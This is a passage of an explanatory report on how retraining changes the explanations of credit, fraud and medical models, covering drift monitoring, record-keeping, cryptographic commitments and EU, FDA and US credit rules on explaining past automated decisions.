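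The gap between the groups grew from 27.7 to 34.2 percentage points. Age was not among the five inputs with the largest SHAP values before or after the change, so a list of top inputs would not have pointed to it. An auditor would have had to calculate each group's error rates, which requires outcomes.

Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several monitors and ordering an audit if any of them raises an alarm. Their combination raised an alarm in all 22 tests, including one in which the AUC did not change. Every test included drift, so the combination's false-alarm rate is unknown. One of its parts is a surrogate decision tree, which they refitted to the altered records. Small trees can change a lot when fitted to different people, as State and colleagues' two income trees did, so some of the alarms may have come from the trees.

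### Fraud cases and ordinary payments

An average over all cases can hide a change in the cases that matter most. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, audited the explanations of a fraud model over 21 months of artificial card transactions. Wu calculated each input's share of the total SHAP importance for each month, then measured the distance between each month's shares and the next month's. Identical shares give a distance of 0.

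Wu did this for all transactions, actual frauds, and the 1% of transactions with the highest scores. One model stayed fixed after training on the first three months of data. Another was retrained every month on all the data up to that point.

| Transactions | Average monthly movement, fixed model | Average monthly movement, monthly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| Frauds | 0.057 | 0.074 |
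| Highest-scoring 1% | 0.043 | 0.061 |

With the fixed model, explanations of frauds changed almost five times as much as explanations of all transactions. Retraining increased the change in every group, tripling it for all transactions but adding only about 30% for frauds.

Part of the gap between frauds and other transactions is probably noise, because averages over smaller samples fluctuate more. Wu used up to 2,000 transactions a month for the overall figure but had only 258 to 592 frauds a month. When Wu recalculated the overall figure with different sample sizes, it was 0.017 with 1,000 transactions, 0.012 with 2,000 and 0.009 with 5,000. The figure for frauds was still more than three times the largest of these.

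However, none of those samples was as small as the fraud samples. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and the fall from 0.017 to 0.012 fits this almost exactly. The same pattern gives an error of about 0.027 for 400 transactions. On that estimate, fraud explanations moved about twice as far as the others, not five times. The audit covers one model on synthetic data, and Wu calls it exploratory and gives no margins of error.

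A bank should audit explanations for the payments its staff investigate as well as for all payments. Confirmed frauds are the better group to study, but the bank may learn about them months later. The highest-scoring 1% of payments is available immediately, but a new version of the model selects a different 1%, so some of the measured change between versions comes from the selection rather than the explanations.

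### Explaining a model that updates after every case

A monthly audit is too slow for a model that learns from each new case, and recalculating every explanation from scratch takes too much computing. In *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2022) suggest explaining only what has changed since a reference version. The user decides how large a change must be before the program reports it. If that threshold is too low, people would be overwhelmed with reports, including some about changes that the next few cases reverse.

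One way to measure the change is to average the difference between the two versions' outputs. That works for decisions but can miss a change in the reasons for them. In the toy loan model, an applicant with an income of 2 and a history of 2 scores 6 under both versions. Measured against the average applicant, her attributions are −6 for income and −2 for history under version 1, and −3 and −4 under version 2, so the main reason for her refusal changes from income to history.

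In *Explaining Change in Models and Data with Global Feature Importance and Effects*, a later paper, Muschalik and colleagues describe a way to keep importance scores up to date. After each case, the program calculates

new importance = (1 − α) × old importance + α × importance in the latest case

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If an input's importance was 0.20, the latest case gives 0.50 and α is 0.1, the new value is 0.23. To find the importance in a single case, the program replaces the input with a value from another record and measures how much the model's error rises. It draws the replacement from a small store of past records in which recent ones are more likely to remain.

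A small α makes the score smoother but slower to respond. With α at 0.001, half of the score comes from cases at least 693 steps old, and that half describes earlier versions of the model. This is harmless when each update is tiny, but after a sudden change the score mixes the old and new rules and describes neither accurately. An operator could use the score to follow trends, but it would be a poor basis for telling an applicant why the current version refused her.

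As with SHAP, the result depends on whether the program draws replacement values without regard to the case's other inputs or only from records that resemble the case. According to Muschalik and colleagues, the first method reflects the structure of the model, while the second also reflects patterns in the data. An operator that switched methods between updates could mistake the resulting difference for a change in the model.

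### Records that keep a past decision explainable

Suppose the toy lender refuses an applicant under version 1, and she asks for the reason six months later, when version 2 is in use. An employee who runs her application through version 2 would conclude that the reason was her credit history, when it was her income. To give her the correct reason, the lender needs version 1 and several other records.

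| What the lender saves | Why it needs it later |
|---|---|
| The version's weights and the dates of its use | To run the application through the model that decided it |
| The application exactly as the model received it | Her file may have changed since |
| The baseline, settings and random seed of the explanation method | To reproduce the same attributions |
| The explanation and any advice she received | To check what the lender told or promised her |
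| The training data or a precise description of them, the training seed and the software | To investigate why the version learned its rule |
| Approval and error rates for each group | To find out whether an update introduced a bias |

The main reason an explanation gives can depend on the baseline, which is easy to forget. The explanation method's seed matters if the method uses random samples, as LIME does.

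Saving the training seed and data is a poor substitute for saving the weights, because retraining may not reproduce the model exactly. Small differences in hardware or software can change the order of calculations and how their results are rounded. For most scoring models, the weights take up very little storage. A network with 11,000 weights needs about 44 kilobytes.

Keeping every version of a large language model can be expensive. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. A developer that released such a model every five hours, the pace at which Cursor can update its coding model, would need about 3,500 terabytes of storage for each year of releases. The developer could instead save an explanation of each decision when the model makes it and keep only some versions, but then it couldn't answer new questions about decisions made by the deleted versions.

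Ferrario and Loi propose that a lender keep a record of all the counterfactual explanations it gave before each retraining. Before releasing a new version of the model, the lender could then count how many people would be refused even after doing what it told them. It could then decide whether to honour the old advice, change the model or warn the people affected.

Group-level results are worth saving separately because the lender may have to delete the data behind them. Since July 2026, EU law has allowed more companies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when no other data would do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first. A bias can return at the next retraining, and the lender may have to collect the data again to check for it. If it has kept the old approval rates for each group, it can at least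 compare them with the new version's.

### Proving which rule made the decision

Records help only if outsiders can trust them. A lender could publish its model, but the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in a 2017 law-review article, quoted by Ferrario and Loi, that "systems that change over time cannot be fully understood through transparency alone". Someone who reads the code may still not learn why the model made a particular decision. If the operator retrains often, the published version may be out of date before anyone has analysed it.

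Full publication can also be more than the public needs. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a summary of the same work, proposes partial transparency, in which the operator discloses some facts, keeps others secret and uses cryptography to prove how the two are related. The aim is procedural regularity, Kroll and colleagues' term for announcing a rule in advance and applying it consistently to everyone.

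One of the tools is a cryptographic commitment. Before version 1 makes any decisions, the lender uses the model's weights and a secret key to calculate a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the lender can't later produce different weights that match it. If an applicant disputes her refusal, an auditor given the weights and key can check them against the code and run her application through the model. The lender can also use a zero-knowledge proof to convince others that the committed model gave this result, without revealing the weights.

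The lender would publish a new, dated code each time it retrained the model. It could not then claim that version 2 had made a decision that came from version 1, or quietly use a stricter model for some applicants. If the model changes after every case, publishing a code for each version might be impractical, and the lender could instead announce the procedure that updates the model as its rule.

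The method cannot show that a rule is fair. A hospital could prove that it scored all its patients with the same model even if that model predicted costs instead of medical need. Kroll and colleagues see procedural regularity as a basis for investigating discrimination, since an investigator first has to know which rule to examine. The method also does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful. For large networks, the proofs still require a lot of computing.

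### Retraining under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has the most detailed rules on updates, but most of them don't apply yet. It classes systems for credit scoring and hiring as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. That July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

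Before selling or using a high-risk system, its provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Providers of credit and hiring systems generally do this assessment themselves. They must repeat it after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

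Ordinary retraining can therefore go ahead without a new assessment if the provider planned for it. For example, a lender might state in its original documents that it will retrain every quarter on the last five years of loans and release a new version only if it passes set tests of accuracy and differences between groups. If the lender later added applicants' social media posts as an input, it would probably need a new assessment. The Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to those systems don't count as substantial if the provider set them out in advance.

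The definition of a substantial modification concerns compliance and purpose, not explanations. An update that changed the main reason for thousands of refusals would probably not count as one if the model remained accurate and otherwise compliant. A provider could limit changes in attributions as part of its own release tests, but the Act does not specifically require such a limit.

The Act addresses feedback loops more directly, requiring providers of systems that continue to learn to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. Its introductory notes describe continued learning as automatic adaptation, so it is less clear whether this duty covers a lender whose staff retrain the model once a year, although the same loop can arise there. The 2026 amendment also mentions feedback loops as a case where companies may especially need sensitive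 data to check for bias. It allows the companies it newly covers to use such data, but this permission does not create a duty to check.

Older systems may be exempt from these rules for years. As now worded, the EU's Act covers a system already in use when the high-risk duties begin only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act's introductory notes treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A private lender that put its model into use before December 2027 might therefore keep retraining it with the same design and purpose and never come under the high-risk rules, even though each version would have new weights.

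Providers will also have to monitor their systems for as long as they are in use. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan this monitoring, with a voluntary template. That guidance would be a good place to recommend checking explanations after an update.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people seriously affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the decision's main elements and of the role a high-risk AI system played in it. The right covers uses such as credit scoring, benefits and recruitment, which are listed in both the Act and an unofficial guide, Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*.

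The postponement did not include this article, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it depends on which systems are classified as high-risk, and the classification rules do not take effect until December 2027. It is unclear whether a refused applicant could rely on the article before then.

The right concerns a decision already made, so the explanation should describe the model version used to make it. The Act also requires operators to keep logs from high-risk systems, generally for at least six months, although banks follow the record-keeping rules in financial law. Outside banking, a person who asks for an explanation after a year might find that the relevant log no longer exists. Article 86 does not require the company to contact the person again if an update makes the explanation out of date.

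Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she asked how the assessment worked.

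The Court decided that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

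The case did not involve a retrained model, but the words "actually applied" clearly imply that a company should not answer such a request by running the data through its current version, since it would then describe a procedure it had not applied. To answer accurately, it needs the old version or a good record of how that version worked. The explanation concerns what would have changed the past result. It does not guarantee that the same change would work now, and the judgment does not require a company to warn people when it no longer would.

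### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a medical device. This requirement would make frequent retraining slow and expensive. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

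The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a manufacturer's plan for updates have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The method covers the new data, the retraining procedure, the tests a new version must pass and how the update will reach users. A company whose software detects pneumonia in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it misses no more cases than before in any major patient group. Using the software to detect tumours would be a new purpose and would need a new application.

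The EU treats planned changes similarly, but a European lender would usually assess its own plan, while the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. The guidance also recommends telling users about updates, for example through revised instructions. A radiologist could then learn that the software had changed and how the change affected its accuracy.

The tests focus on whether the device remains safe and effective. If the device highlights the part of an X-ray that influenced its result, the manufacturer could also test whether those highlights stay stable, but the guidance does not generally require this. The guidance also has no specific procedure for revisiting explanations that doctors received from an earlier version.

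### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders had to explain credit refusals long before modern machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender must usually notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses her, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, a requirement that also applies when the lender uses a complicated model.

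An applicant who has to ask a lender for the reasons it refused her has 60 days to do so, and the lender then has 30 days to reply. The lender may therefore send its reasons about three months after the refusal, when a lender that retrains its model every month could be using its third new version. Reasons calculated from that version might name factors that played little part in the refusal, so the lender has to use the version that scored her.

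Regulation B also requires lenders to keep a consumer's application for 25 months, along with the information they used to evaluate it and any written statement of reasons. It doesn't expressly mention the model's weights or the baseline for the explanation. A lender could therefore keep every required document and still be unable to check, a year later, whether the reasons it gave were correct.

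The rules include provisions for models that change. For example, a lender that uses age in a credit score must periodically check that the scoring system still predicts well, and adjust it if necessary. But the duty to give reasons applies to the original decision and ends once the lender has explained it accurately. Regulation B does not require a second letter when a later version of the model would refuse the same applicant for a different reason.
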